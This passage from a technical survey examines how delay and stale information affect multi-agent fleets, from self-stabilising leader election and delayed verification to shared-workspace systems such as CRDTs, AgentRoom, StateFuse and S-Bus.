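Agents can also lose contact because the links between them come and go. Altisen, Devismes and colleagues (2021), in *On Implementing Stabilizing Leader Election with Weak Assumptions on Network Dynamics*, studied how much contact a self-stabilising system needs. Their test problem is leader election, in which all agents must settle on the identifier of one agent that exists. A fault may have left the agents with a "fake" identifier that belongs to nobody, so the problem is a small test of correctness as well as agreement.

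Time is divided into rounds, and in each round an agent broadcasts a message to whichever agents it can currently reach, without knowing which ones they are. Information can travel through several agents over several rounds, even if no complete path exists at any one moment. Altisen and colleagues classify networks by which agents can reach which others in this way, and how quickly. If there is a limit on how long this takes, it is Δ rounds.

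| | Always within Δ rounds | Again and again within Δ rounds, but with unlimited waits between | Always eventually, with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent can reach every other | Self-stabilising, in bounded time | Self-stabilising, no bound on time | Self-stabilising, no bound on time |
| At least one agent can reach all others | Pseudo-stabilising only, no bound on time | Impossible | Impossible |
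| All agents can reach at least one | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The results concern deterministic algorithms, and "impossible" rules out even pseudo-stabilisation.

The bottom row includes fleets in which every other agent reports to one collector and receives nothing back. Each reporting agent has to choose a leader without ever learning another agent's identifier, so it ends up choosing itself. In the middle row, the problem is an agent that receives messages but can't get its own through to the others. If the others have chosen it as leader, they cannot distinguish it from a fake identifier and must eventually drop it, so no state with that leader is safe.

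*Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of High Dynamics* (Altisen, Devismes and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for the three networks in the top row. When every agent can always reach every other within Δ rounds, and the agents know Δ, each agent stores a leader's identifier with a counter. Only the leader sends out a count of 0. The count rises by 1 every round, including when one agent passes it to another, and agents prefer the lowest identifier they hear of. An agent whose count reaches 2Δ drops that leader and names itself leader.

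A fake leader never sends a new claim with age 0, so its identifier disappears within 2Δ rounds. The lowest real identifier then reaches everyone within another Δ. If Δ is 5 rounds, the fleet has the right leader after at most 15. Passing on a claim does not make it younger, so agents can't keep a false claim from expiring by repeating it, as they could if each message renewed its expiry date. But this works only because the agents know Δ. Without a known limit, they couldn't tell whether a leader that had long been silent didn't exist or was just out of reach.

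In the other two networks of the top row, the agents need to know exactly how many of them there are; an upper limit is not enough. They collect identifiers until the list of real agents is complete and the fake ones have been pushed out. This exact count would be hard to supply in a fleet that starts helpers on demand. If contact is only eventual, the algorithm also needs counters that can grow without limit.

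In these networks, no deadline can be guaranteed for agreeing on a permanent leader. With a deadline of 1,000 rounds, for example, the network may have no links until the deadline has passed, since it only has to connect the agents later. Suppose the agents still agree on a leader in time. If a different agent had been in that leader's place from the start, the others would still have received no messages, so they would have behaved the same way and chosen an agent that was not in the network. The same argument works for any other number of rounds.

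The algorithm for eventual contact is nevertheless fast when messages get through quickly. If they get through within Δ rounds, it finishes within Δ + 1 rounds, although no agent knows Δ. With an unknown bound, a fleet may be right after six rounds every time anyone checks, but its agents can't use the passage of six rounds as evidence that they are right.

### Late correction

Many fleets include a verifier, an agent that checks other agents' claims against evidence. Checking takes time, and the agent being checked may have changed its belief before the correction arrives. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models this delay, representing each agent's belief as a number. Some agents permanently hold the true value. In each round, the others move their beliefs towards their neighbours', and a separate verifier subtracts from each of these beliefs a fraction of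 the error it had δ rounds earlier. Faulty agents may add a constant push away from the truth.

If neighbours influence each other equally, the network's error splits into independent patterns. Without the faulty push, each pattern follows

e(t + 1) = a·e(t) − β·e(t − δ).

Here e is the error, a is the share of it that remains after averaging, and β is the strength of the verifier's correction. As the pull from averaging vanishes, a approaches 1 and only the verifier reduces the error. The error then dies out only if β is below

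2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

This limit is 1 at a delay of one round, about 0.618 at two, 0.445 at three and 0.285 at five. For long delays it is roughly inversely proportional to the delay.

Suppose an agent's belief has been 8 too high for several rounds and the verifier's corrections arrive two rounds late. The table shows the error in every third round.

| Correction strength β | Round 0 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 9 | Round 12 |
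|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 8 | −4 | −4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 8 | −16 | 8 | 24 | −56 |

At full strength, the first correction removes the error completely. But two more corrections for the old error of 8 are already on their way, and they take the belief to −16. Although the verifier is always right about the truth and about the error it observed, its corrections move the belief further and further from the truth.

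Averaging without delay allows stronger correction. With a two-round verification delay and a = 0.5, the limit on β rises from 0.618 to about 0.781. But if averaging is delayed as much as verification, the two strengths add up, and their sum must stay below the original limit for every pattern. Averaging alone can then make the error grow. This averaging differs from that in the earlier two-agent example because an agent's information about its own belief is also delayed.

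Delay also limits how well a verifier can counter a persistent fault. If a faulty agent adds 1 to the error in every round and only the verifier corrects it, a stable fleet settles at an error of 1/β and stays wrong for as long as the fault lasts. With a two-round delay, β must stay below 0.618 for the fleet to be stable, so the remaining error is more than 1.6. With a five-round delay, it is more than 3.5.

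The overshoot depends on what the verifier sends. An adjustment such as "go down by 8" causes overshoot if the agent has already come down. A full answer such as "the answer is 4" avoids this, because an agent that replaces its belief with 4 ends up at 4 however old the message is, provided that the answer hasn't changed. Dung and colleagues' agents replace old inputs in this way. A verifier that sends a full answer with its evidence therefore seems safer than one that sends adjustments, at least where it can work out the answer.

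### Tests on language models

Itkin tested six language models with eight numerical questions. A program outside the models calculated each suggested correction from the true answer and an earlier estimate. The prompt told three agents to follow this correction and their peers' estimates, and to use no outside knowledge. The main comparison used a correction strength of 0.5 and a lag of zero or five rounds. By the formula, a strength of 0.5 is safe with no lag but well above the limit of 0.285 at a lag of five rounds.

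In five of the six models, errors varied more at the longer lag on all eight questions. In Qwen3.6-35B, the typical variation was almost five times as large. The pattern was less consistent in the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo. At the longer lag, 96 to 100% of runs in the other five models clearly overshot the true answer in both directions, compared with 58% for Mistral-Nemo. At zero lag, almost no runs did.

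This analysis was exploratory and included all runs. The original plan was to compare only runs in which the estimates moved by more than a set amount, but two models had no such runs at zero lag. Itkin also found that the program had mislabelled the lags, and corrected this in the analysis. More importantly, the experiment imposed the correction rule from the model. It therefore shows that language models can follow late instructions closely enough to reproduce the swings, but not that ordinary fact-checking produces them.

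A larger study in September 2026 came closer to ordinary fact-checking. It used 400 factual questions, 200 from PsiloQA and 200 from TruthfulQA. Three agents built on a Qwen 3.8 model discussed each question with four fixed participants that always gave wrong answers. Another copy of the model acted as verifier and could read a short piece of evidence, which for TruthfulQA included the reference answer. Each discussion ran for 47 rounds, and the verifier responded either to the agents' current answers or to their answers from five rounds earlier.

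The study was meant to test whether the share of wrong answers fluctuated more when verification was late. It couldn't establish even the direction of the effect, because agents often declined to answer, and an abstention is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how one fills these gaps, the average change in fluctuation could lie anywhere from −0.21 to 0.21 on PsiloQA and from −0.14 to 0.13 on TruthfulQA. Only 18 of the 400 questions had no gaps in the part of the discussions that Itkin analysed.

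A later analysis of the same data found that agents abstained slightly less often on TruthfulQA when verification was late (11.6% of answers, down from 12.8%). The share of correct answers showed no clear change on either set. Factual answers may behave differently from numbers, since an agent that has dropped a false claim can't overshoot the truth. But Itkin shows that errors which can't go below zero may still rise and fall repeatedly if a faulty agent keeps pushing. For now, the formula is a good reason to test a strong, slow verifier before relying on it, but it can't be used to calculate how strong the verifier can safely be.

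### Delays an operator can limit

The operator can control some delays. Ordinary software around the agents can read a probe every minute, send each agent's latest conclusions on a timer, and make an agent reload shared information before it takes an important step. It can also stop a tool call that takes more than ten minutes. These limits are better placed in software than in the prompt, because an agent may fail to follow an instruction to check its messages.

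An operator can also enforce a maximum age by having the software reject older information. This requires every claim to include the time of the observation behind it, and clocks that agree reasonably well. Agents then never act on information older than the limit, but they may be left without any. If Agent 1's last report about the database has expired, it should treat the database's condition as unknown, and someone has to decide whether refunds go out in the meantime.

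Similarly, a timeout shows only that no answer came within ten minutes, not whether the other agent has crashed or is still working. If the operator starts a replacement, the original agent's answer may still arrive an hour later, like the messages from departed members in Daggitt and Griffin's model. The software can discard such answers if each one records which agent and which attempt it came from.

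No setting can make an agent read a message during a long calculation without interrupting the work and perhaps losing it. The operator also cannot reconnect a device that has gone offline, or hurry a person whose approval the agent needs. In the payments chain, suppose Agent 1 starts a two-hour job just before Agent 2's update arrives. The deadline for Agent 3 then rises from 11 minutes to 131. If Agent 1 runs on a laptop that its owner may close at any time, Agent 3 has no deadline.

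## Environments that keep changing

Dung and colleagues count a sequence of events as a run only if the environment eventually stops changing, so their theorems don't cover a fleet whose environment never settles. Dijkstra's guarantee is similarly limited because it describes recovery after the last fault. Yet many facts that agents report, such as the load on a server, keep changing for as long as anyone needs them.

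### When facts change faster than they spread

In the chain of three agents from the previous section, a change in the probe's result reaches Agent 3 within 11 minutes. Suppose the result switches between "fault" and "no fault" every 11 minutes, and each change takes the full 11 minutes to reach Agent 3. Agent 3 then learns of each result just as the probe switches to the other one, so it is always wrong, even though every agent follows its rules and every message arrives on time. Agent 3 would still become right once the result stopped switching, but that doesn't help customers in the meantime.

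The assumption is stronger than necessary. The convergence proof works claim by claim, so a claim becomes right once the facts it depends on stop changing, even if the rest of the environment keeps changing. With a deadline, those facts don't have to stop changing permanently. For example, agent 3 is right whenever the probe's result has stayed the same for the last 11 minutes.

Each change can make Agent 3 wrong for at most 11 minutes, so if the result changes once an hour on average, Agent 3 is wrong at most 18% of the time. At one change a day, the limit is 0.8%. At six changes an hour, the limit is over 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

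For numerical facts, the size of an agent's error can also have a limit. If the temperature in a server room never changes by more than 2 degrees an hour, an 11-minute-old reading is off by less than 0.4 degrees. An agent can't be slightly wrong about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a database is healthy, so the useful limits for those facts are on time or probability.

### How quickly a report goes stale

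Suppose a fact changes at random moments, λ times an hour on average, and past changes have no effect on later ones. The chance that it has changed at least once since a report of age D is

1 − e^(−λD).

A fact may also change back, which makes the old report true again by luck. If the fact switches between two states at the same rate in both directions, the chance that the report is wrong is (1 − e^(−2λD))/2. The table gives both figures for an average of one change an hour.

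| Age of the report | Chance of at least one change | Chance that the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10% | 9% |
| 30 minutes (five hops of six minutes) | 39% | 32% |
| 2 hours | 86% | 49% |

A very old report is therefore about as useful as a coin toss.

Changes between two states rarely happen at the same rate in both directions. Suppose a database runs for an average of 99 hours before failing and takes an average of one hour to recover. After half an hour, a report that it is healthy has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, while a report that it is unhealthy has a 39% chance. Using the same expiry time for both would mean discarding "healthy" reports too early or keeping "unhealthy" reports too long.

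Conclusions that rest on several facts go stale faster. If a conclusion needs ten independent facts, each changing once an hour on average, and all the reports are six minutes old, the chance that at least one fact has changed is 63%. It makes little sense to demand that a large fleet's whole picture be right at once. A designer can set limits for individual claims instead, and the formula then gives the maximum age. At one change an hour, a 5% chance of change allows reports up to about three minutes old, and a 1% chance allows 36 seconds. (Real changes often cluster. A database that has just recovered may be more likely than usual to fail again, so the average rate understates the risk at that point.)

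When an agent can take only a limited number of readings, it must also choose which facts to reread. Cho and Garcia-Molina studied this problem for local copies of web pages in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*. Using more than four months of data from 270 web sites, they found that a better schedule made the copies much fresher. If a fact changes at random at an average rate λ and the agent rereads it at regular intervals of length I, the agent's copy is current for a share (1 − e^(−λI))/(λI) of the time. Suppose the agent can take ten readings an hour, and one fact changes once an hour while another changes nine times. Splitting the readings one to nine keeps each copy current 63% of the time. Splitting them equally keeps the copy of the slow-changing fact current 91% of the time and the other copy 46%. The average is higher because the fast-changing fact soon changes again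 after any extra reading. If that fact matters more, the agent should give it more weight.

Staleness also depends on fleet size. *The Age of Gossip in Networks* (Yates, 2021) measures staleness as *version age*, the number of versions an agent's copy is behind the source. Under gossip, in which agents forward updates to one another at random times, the average version age in a fully connected network grows with the logarithm of the number of agents. *Network Connectivity–Information Freshness Tradeoff in Information Dissemination Over Networks* (Srivastava and Ulukus, 2024) reports that on a ring it grows with the square root. If each agent's total sending rate stays the same, going from a thousand agents to a million roughly doubles the average version age in the fully connected network and multiplies it by about 32 on the ring. *Age of Gossip With Time-Varying Topologies* (2024) notes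 that extra links never increase version age, so no other layout has a lower version age than the fully connected one.

### Recovery from one change at a time

A designer may be able to guarantee a safety property during recovery, even when full recovery takes a long time. *Superstabilizing Protocols for Dynamic Distributed Systems* (1997) introduced *superstabilisation* for networks in which links and machines come and go. A superstabilising system is self-stabilising, and if the network changes while the system is in a legitimate state, a weaker safety property, the *passage predicate*, holds throughout the recovery. In the payments fleet, the predicate might be that refunds wait whenever Agent 1 has lost its source of information about the database's health. Refunds might then wait needlessly while a replacement for Agent 2 starts up, but none would go out while Agent 1 lacked that information.

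Superstabilising systems also recover quickly, typically within a fixed number of rounds regardless of network size. But both guarantees cover only a single change, such as adding or removing one link or machine, and only if the system had fully recovered from the previous change. *A framework for proving the self-organization of dynamic systems* (2010) shows that even ordinary self-stabilisation fails if the network can keep changing arbitrarily. It also describes a method that freezes the system after a change until the network is repaired. If changes came faster than repairs, such a system would presumably stay frozen.

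*Gradual stabilisation* allows several changes at once. *Gradual Stabilization*, by Altisen, Devismes and colleagues, defines it as self-stabilisation with an extra guarantee that, after a limited number of changes of a specified type, the system quickly regains a minimum quality and then meets increasingly strict requirements until it is fully correct. Each level of recovery has its own deadline, measured in rounds.

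The example is a network of machines that must keep their clocks synchronised. The clocks count up to a fixed number and start again. One step may add and remove several machines. The algorithm then gives the following guarantees.

| Time after the change | What holds |
|---|---|
| At once | Neighbours that were both running before the change differ by at most one tick |
| Within one round | All neighbours, including new machines, differ by at most one tick |
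| At most (μ + 1)D + 1 rounds later | The whole network has at most two clock values, one tick apart |

D is the number of links between the two machines farthest apart, and μ is a setting at least as large as the maximum number of machines. In a fleet of at most ten machines, with μ = 10 and D = 3, the last stage takes up to 34 rounds and full recovery takes up to 35. If a round takes a minute, the fleet may need 35 minutes without another change before the guarantees apply again. A fleet that starts a helper every ten minutes might never go that long without a change.

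The network must also stay connected, and if the clocks count high enough, every new machine needs a link to a machine that was already running, unless all of those have left. Suppose a new machine p is linked only to another new machine q, which is linked to an old machine r. When p and q start, p has no information about r and may set its clock to 0 while r's is at 3. There is then no value q's clock can be set to that is within one tick of both. The same problem could arise in an agent fleet if a new helper were briefed only by other new helpers.

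### Networks of sensing devices

Superstabilisation and gradual stabilisation deal with changes in the network. Research on *computational fields* treats a change in a sensor's reading the same way as a change in the network, which makes it a closer match for a fleet that reports on its environment.

A computational field gives every device in a network a value. *Type-Based Self-Stabilisation for Computational Fields* (Damiani and Viroli, 2015) uses the example of devices that guide people through a building. Devices at an exit hold 0. Every other device repeatedly reads its neighbours' values, adds the distance to each neighbour, and keeps the smallest result. The values settle at each device's distance to the nearest exit, and if an exit closes, they settle again at the new distances. The final values depend only on the network and the current sensor readings, not on the devices' history.

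This works because each device must increase a neighbour's value, up to some maximum, before using it, and a higher value going in must never give a lower value coming out. Damiani and Viroli show that the method can fail if devices pass values on unchanged. Suppose agents share the lowest price any of them has found, and each keeps the lowest it hears. If the supplier cuts the price from 80 to 70, every agent soon has 70. If the supplier then raises it to 100, the agents keep hearing 70 from one another and never drop it. Like the payments agents after the probe recovers, they keep repeating something that nothing outside the group supports any more. According to *Engineering Resilient Collective Adaptive Systems by Self-Stabilisation* (Viroli, Audrito and colleagues, 2017), agents can track both rises and falls if they instead collect the values in one direction, towards a single device.

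These results still hold only if the environment stops changing for long enough. Viroli and colleagues give no formal guarantee of how quickly their algorithms stabilise, and compare different versions by simulation. In *Self-adaptation to Device Distribution Changes* (2016), Beal, Viroli and colleagues guarantee that outputs converge if the inputs do. They also model information as travelling at a limited speed, so a device can have only old information about distant events.

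Mo, Dasgupta and Beal (2021), in *Stability and Resilience of Distributed Information Spreading in Aggregate Computing*, point out that self-stabilisation by itself has no notion of robustness to disturbances. A system may recover perfectly once they stop and still behave badly while they continue. Miller, Bianchi and Dörfler (2025), in *Convergence and Robustness Bounds for Distributed Asynchronous Shortest-Path*, fill this gap for distance estimates like those in the building. If every link's length can vary upwards from its normal value by at most ε, and no shortest path contains more than m devices, then after a start-up period no estimate exceeds the normal distance by more than

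(m − 1) × ε.

With six devices on the longest path and links that are up to 2 metres longer than normal, the error is at most 10 metres. This guarantee depends on how far the lengths move from normal, not how often they change, so it holds even if they change at every step. Slower communication lengthens the start-up period but does not increase the final error. The result requires that every device updates and communicates within a known time, and that messages between two devices arrive in order.

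The start-up period can be long when estimates are too low. Suppose two devices 1 metre apart both have an estimate of 0, but the exit is now 100 metres away. They count up from each other's estimates, as routers 1 and 4 did, and need about 100 steps to reach the right distance. Mo and colleagues analyse a faster method, in which a device raises its estimate by a larger amount whenever its newly calculated value differs from its current one. But if the links keep varying slightly, the two values almost always differ, so the estimate repeatedly climbs to a ceiling and falls back. The remedy is a *dead zone*, a threshold below which the device ignores differences. With a wider dead zone, the device tolerates larger disturbances but recovers more slowly.

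### Following a moving average

For averages, the limit on error depends directly on how fast the facts change. Suppose two agents each watch one queue of customers, and both need the average length. If they start from their own readings and repeatedly average their estimates, they agree on the average of the *first* readings and stay there. *Tutorial on dynamic average consensus* (2018) describes an early remedy, in which each agent also adds every change in its own reading to its estimate:

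rate of change of xᵢ = −(sum over neighbours j of aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)) + rate of change of uᵢ.

Here xᵢ is agent i's estimate, uᵢ is its reading, and aᵢⱼ is how strongly it moves towards agent j's estimate. In the long run, no agent's error exceeds

γ/λ̂₂,

where γ measures how differently the agents' readings are changing, and λ̂₂ measures how well the network connects them.

Suppose queue 1 grows by 60 customers an hour while queue 2 stays the same, and each agent moves its estimate towards the other's at a rate of 10 times the gap between them per hour. The average grows by 30 an hour. Agent 1's estimate settles at 1.5 customers above the average and agent 2's at 1.5 below, within the formula's limit of about 2.1. If queue 1 grew twice as fast, the errors would double. If both queues grew by 60 an hour, there would be no error, because each agent would add the right change by itself.

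Better methods can reduce the error further. *Dynamic Active Average Consensus and its Application in Containment Control* (2020) explains that agents can't track an average that changes arbitrarily fast without error unless they know something in advance about how the readings behave. *A Novel Dynamic Event-triggered Mechanism for Dynamic Average Consensus* (2023) presents a scheme with zero error when the readings' size and rate of change both stay within limits.

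The early method can track a changing fact but can't recover from a fault, because it relies on the estimates and the readings having the same total. If a fault adds 4 to agent 1's estimate, the exchange spreads the extra 4 over both agents but never removes it, so each ends up with an additional error of 2. An agent that leaves the fleet permanently can cause a lasting error in the same way. A fleet that uses this method would need a way to restart the calculation from current readings.

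### Actions that change the facts

The environmental changes discussed so far happen independently of the agents. But agents also change the environment when they act, which the deductive database model leaves out. An agent with an outdated picture of the environment can then act in ways that keep that picture outdated.

Suppose Agent 2 has no probe. It looks at the last 20 payments sent to the database and considers the database unhealthy if more than half of them failed. The database breaks down and 20 payments in a row fail. Agent 2 tells Agent 1, which switches all payments to the backup. Ten minutes later the database recovers, but no payments are being sent to it, so the last 20 are still the same 20 failures. Agent 2 keeps reporting that the database is unhealthy, so Agent 1 keeps avoiding it.

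None of the conditions in Dung and colleagues' theorem rules this out. No claim depends on itself, because the circle runs through the environment. The claim leads to the switch, which prevents the observation that would correct the claim. The facts that the agents can sense have also stopped changing. The superagent too would conclude from 20 failures that the database is unhealthy, so by the model's standard the agents are right.

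The agents can correct their outdated conclusion if they keep testing the database. If Agent 1 sends one payment a minute through it, then ten minutes after the recovery only half of the last 20 payments have failed, and Agent 2 changes its conclusion. During the outage, however, this testing causes one failed payment a minute.

In other cases, the agent's action makes an accurate report false. Suppose an agent divides 100 payments between databases A and B every ten minutes, using a report on the previous ten minutes. If the report shows 60 for A and 40 for B, the agent moves the difference of 20 from A to B, leaving A with 40 and B with 60. After the next report it moves 20 back, and the cycle repeats forever. The database shown as busier in the latest report is always the less busy one now, even though each report was accurate for the period it described. If the agent moved only a quarter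 of the difference each time, the split would go from 60 and 40 to 55 and 45, then to 52.5 and 47.5 on average, and the environment would settle.

Damiani and Viroli's building has the same kind of feedback loop if the devices add distance for crowded areas. Their theorem assumes that sensor readings of the crowd eventually stop changing. But the crowd moves as people follow the signs, so whether the readings settle depends partly on the signs.

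Feedback can also help. The *Tutorial on dynamic average consensus* describes generators that jointly meet a demand for power. Each estimates the fleet's total shortfall and adjusts its own output, which changes the shortfall they are all estimating. The published methods set the adjustments so that the shortfall shrinks. Mo and colleagues hope to analyse such loops with the small-gain theorem from control theory, under which, roughly, a loop stays stable if each trip round it makes a disturbance smaller. In the two-database example, moving a quarter of the difference halves the imbalance each time, while moving all of it only reverses the imbalance.

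Every action an agent takes also changes the environment for the rest of the fleet. If ten agents each change a fact as often as one agent did before, reports of that fact become outdated ten times as fast.

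## Outdated reads and conflicting writes in shared agent workspaces

Agents' changes to shared files, documents and records are easier to manage than a database failure or a moving crowd, because they all pass through software. The software can merge the changes, reject them or notify the other agents, and systems from 2025 and 2026 do all three.

### Lost updates and outdated premises

Suppose Agents 1 and 2 both open version 7 of a shared incident page. Agent 1 adds that refunds are waiting and saves version 8. Agent 2 adds that the database has failed and saves its whole copy as version 9. Agent 1's line is missing from version 9 because Agent 2 started from version 7. Database engineers call this a *lost update*. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced one in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, which lost the data without warning.

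An agent can also do damage without overwriting anything. In Khan's constructed example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it spends several seconds drafting a flight booking, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June. Khan calls this *stale generation*. In tests with GPT-4o, it occurred at rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three kinds of task. But Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to produce extremes, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in practice.

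### Merging edits automatically

A *conflict-free replicated data type* (CRDT) is a data structure with a built-in rule for combining edits. Each agent can edit its own copy without waiting for the others. Any two copies that have received the same edits are guaranteed to be identical, whatever order the edits arrived in. In shared text, every inserted character has an identifier that fixes its place in every copy. If two agents insert a word at the same point, both words remain. For a single value, such as the owner of a task, a common rule is "last writer wins", under which every copy keeps the same competing value and discards the others.

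In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents write a small web application in one shared document. One agent writes an outline with placeholders, and the others fill them in. Each agent's copy of the document receives the others' edits automatically, half of them within 50 milliseconds and 95% within 200. But a model that is already generating code can't take an edit into account until its next call.

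Pugachev reports no merge failures in 600 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A merge failure is an edit that a person has to sort out by hand, as can happen when two branches of a project in the version-control tool Git change the same lines. Of the 600 runs, 300 tested parallel editing and 300 were sequential, for comparison. The result confirms that the software worked, but it isn't surprising, because a CRDT always produces some merged text.

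The merged code could still contain conflicts in meaning, such as two declarations of the same variable or a value that two agents treated as different types. After manually inspecting 60 of the 600 runs, Pugachev estimated a conflict rate of about 5 to 10%, but called the count preliminary. If the rate is the share of runs with such conflicts, it represents only three to six runs. The paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. These may be shares of the conflicts found. They can't be conflict rates, because the overall rate would then be at least 20%.

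On the dashboard task, the parallel runs produced programs of about 38,000 characters with 1.91 compiler errors per 1,000 characters, or roughly 70 errors each. All copies of each program were identical, errors included. Parallel editing doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the errors, because the sequential versions had 5.93 per 1,000 characters. The parallel runs had the lower error rate on five of the six tasks.

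CodeCRDT's agents also use the shared record to divide the work. An agent writes its name beside a placeholder, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, the agent starts work. Pugachev's proof that no two agents claim the same placeholder assumes that the agents' copies of the record match after the wait, but half of the updates take longer than 50 milliseconds.

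Suppose an update takes 100 milliseconds to reach every copy of a shared file. Agent A claims a job by writing its name in the file at 0 milliseconds, and agent B does the same at 10. A checks its copy at 50 milliseconds and B checks its own at 60. Each sees its own name and starts work. By 110 milliseconds every copy names the same owner, but both agents are doing the job. To prevent this, agents can wait before checking, but a safe wait requires a known limit on delivery time. The wait may need to be up to twice that limit, because B may write its claim just before A's arrives, and B's claim must then reach A.

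### Adding claims and messages

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) combines automatic merging with explicit coordination. The agents, usually two, work in one folder. Each can read any file as soon as another agent saves it, and the software merges simultaneous edits to a file within two seconds. An agent should claim a file before editing it, and the software refuses the claim if another agent has already claimed that file. Agents can also post notes and look up who is working on what. The claims are advisory, so the software still accepts and merges edits from an agent that ignores them.

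Cho and Lee point out that merging alone would keep two incompatible versions of a function, so the program would fail to compile. Such collisions need not be rare. If two agents each picked one of five files at random, they would pick the same one 20% of the time. With three agents, at least two would pick the same file 52% of the time.

In the main comparison, agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a financial ledger with at least 15 files, and a judge built on the same model scored the code on a scale from 0 to 1.

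| Arrangement | Runs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hand the work on in sequence | 6 | 0.333 |
| Two agents in separate folders, combined at the end | 12 | 0.456 |
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents with merged files | 11 | 0.575 |
| Two agents with merged files and instructions to coordinate | 7 | 0.588 |
| AgentRoom, which adds tools for claims and messages | 14 | 0.669 |

Two agents in separate folders did worse than one agent. When both wrote a file with the same name, the later version replaced the earlier one (a lost update). AgentRoom's lead of 0.213 over the separate folders is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The samples are too small to show how much the claims and messages add to merged files.

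The scores also don't isolate the effect of conflicts. Across four tasks and three models, single agents gave up early in 31% of runs, typically after writing one short file, compared with 5% for pairs. Part of AgentRoom's advantage over a single agent may therefore come from pairs giving up less often. Quality declined with more than two agents.

### Keeping contradictions visible

A last-writer-wins record hides disagreements between agents. *StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) describes a shared memory that keeps them visible. Agents only add entries, such as claims, evidence and retractions, and two copies of the memory merge by pooling their entries. Suppose one agent records a project deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March. After the copies merge, an agent that looks up the deadline gets both dates, marked as a conflict. It can choose one for its current task or decline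 to choose, and both claims stay in the memory either way.

StateFuse and a memory that kept only the latest value each answered 97.5% of 282 questions about conflicting facts correctly. Overwriting did little harm because the latest fact was often correct. When StateFuse declined to answer close conflicts, its accuracy fell to 64.9%, and 2.1% of its answers were still confidently wrong. By these figures, declining to answer lost about 92 correct answers and avoided at most one wrong answer.

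Visible conflicts were more useful in a simulated task where agents could check a claim before acting. Agents succeeded every time when their memory preserved the conflicting values and they used a cautious rule to choose between them. When the memory kept only one value, they succeeded in 60% of cases and confidently took a wrong action in the other 40%. Simpler memories that preserved the conflicting values did as well as StateFuse. Volkov and colleagues therefore claim safer handling of contradictions but no general gain in accuracy.

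### Checking versions before saving

Some conflicts need a decision before work can continue. A project plan that contains both "use PostgreSQL" and "use SQLite" is of little help to an agent that has to write the database code. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) handles such conflicts with a version check.

The S-Bus server gives every item in the shared record a version number and logs which versions each agent fetches. An agent gets a new copy only when it fetches the item again. When an agent tries to save an item, the server compares the logged versions with the current ones. It rejects the save if another agent has changed that item, or if any other item the agent fetched has changed since. The agent then has to reread and try again.

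For example, an agent might read version 3 of a database plan, which specifies PostgreSQL, and start writing a migration script. Another agent then switches the plan to SQLite in version 4. The server rejects the script because it relies on version 3, even though no other agent has edited the script itself.

Khan tested the check on four agents that designed a data pipeline. Each wrote one component and read all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated version of another component, compared with none of 638 with it on. The rate without the check was high because all four agents kept changing components that the others depended on.

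A check that blocked outdated saves didn't necessarily improve the work. When four coding agents each had their own item, a judge built on GPT-4o-mini rated every result coherent, 300 with the check and 300 without it. When four agents edited the same item, the judge found contradictions in all 90 results with the check and in 77 of 90 without it. Agents overwrote three quarters of one another's contributions when the check was off. When it was on, agents whose saves were rejected tried again, so more contributions survived and contradicted each other.

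### Old text in a model's context

A version check compares version numbers and can't detect which text a model used. Suppose the agent with the migration script fetches version 4 of the plan after the rejection. The server's log now shows version 4, but the agent's context still contains the old version as well. If the model writes the script from the old text again, the check passes.

The server can detect some uses of old text. If an agent reads version 3 of the plan at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the log still shows version 3, and the server rejects the save if the plan has since changed. This matters because agents often rely on earlier reads. Khan found that 73.9% of references to shared items were to items the agent hadn't fetched in the same step. When earlier fetches were included, the log covered 99.8% of the items that agents reported using. But this shows only that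 the log contained some version of each item, not necessarily the one the agent used, and the agents also overstated what they had used.

In one of Khan's tests, software detected when an agent mentioned a shared item and fetched the latest version for the log, but didn't make the model rewrite its answer. The final record was corrupt in all 20 trials, just as it was with no check. The updated log made the agent's information look current but didn't change what the agent had written.

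### When fresh copies did worse

In one experiment, agents with outdated information produced better results, contrary to Khan's expectation. Four agents built on GPT-4o-mini worked on each of 20 coding tasks, all writing to a single shared item. In the "fresh" runs, every agent kept fetching the current text. In the "stale" runs, one agent stopped fetching after step 5 and worked from a copy made at step 0. It still submitted the current version number with each save, so the version check passed.

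A GPT-4o-mini judge classed the final result as corrupted in 203 of 500 fresh runs (40.6%) and 145 of 499 stale runs (29.1%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but it varied by task. Fresh runs did worse on ten tasks, better on six and the same on four.

According to Khan, agents with the same current text proposed overlapping fixes for the same part of the problem. The stale agent worked from the original problem, so it contributed something different and the group covered more of the problem. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. A follow-up could give all four agents current text but assign each a different part of the problem. If the explanation is right, corruption should fall even with no outdated copies.

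The result shows that fresher reads aren't enough to improve a fleet's work when all its agents edit the same text. Outdated information could still be harmful, because the old copy contained an earlier stage of the work rather than a false statement about the environment. If an agent books a flight for the wrong date, for example, having diverse views doesn't help. Nobody has checked the judge's ratings of these results against human ratings.

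### Limiting the use of old copies

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) adapts a method that processor cores use to keep their local copies of memory consistent. Each agent has a local copy of a shared document and can read it while the copy is valid. To write, an agent must first get exclusive permission from a server, so two agents never write at once. The server marks the other copies invalid either when the writing starts or when the new version is ready. An agent with an invalid copy must fetch the new version before reading the document again.

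The permission expires after 30 seconds by default, so a crashed agent can't block the others forever. Parakhin found that the expiry could also discard valid work when a model took too long to finish writing.

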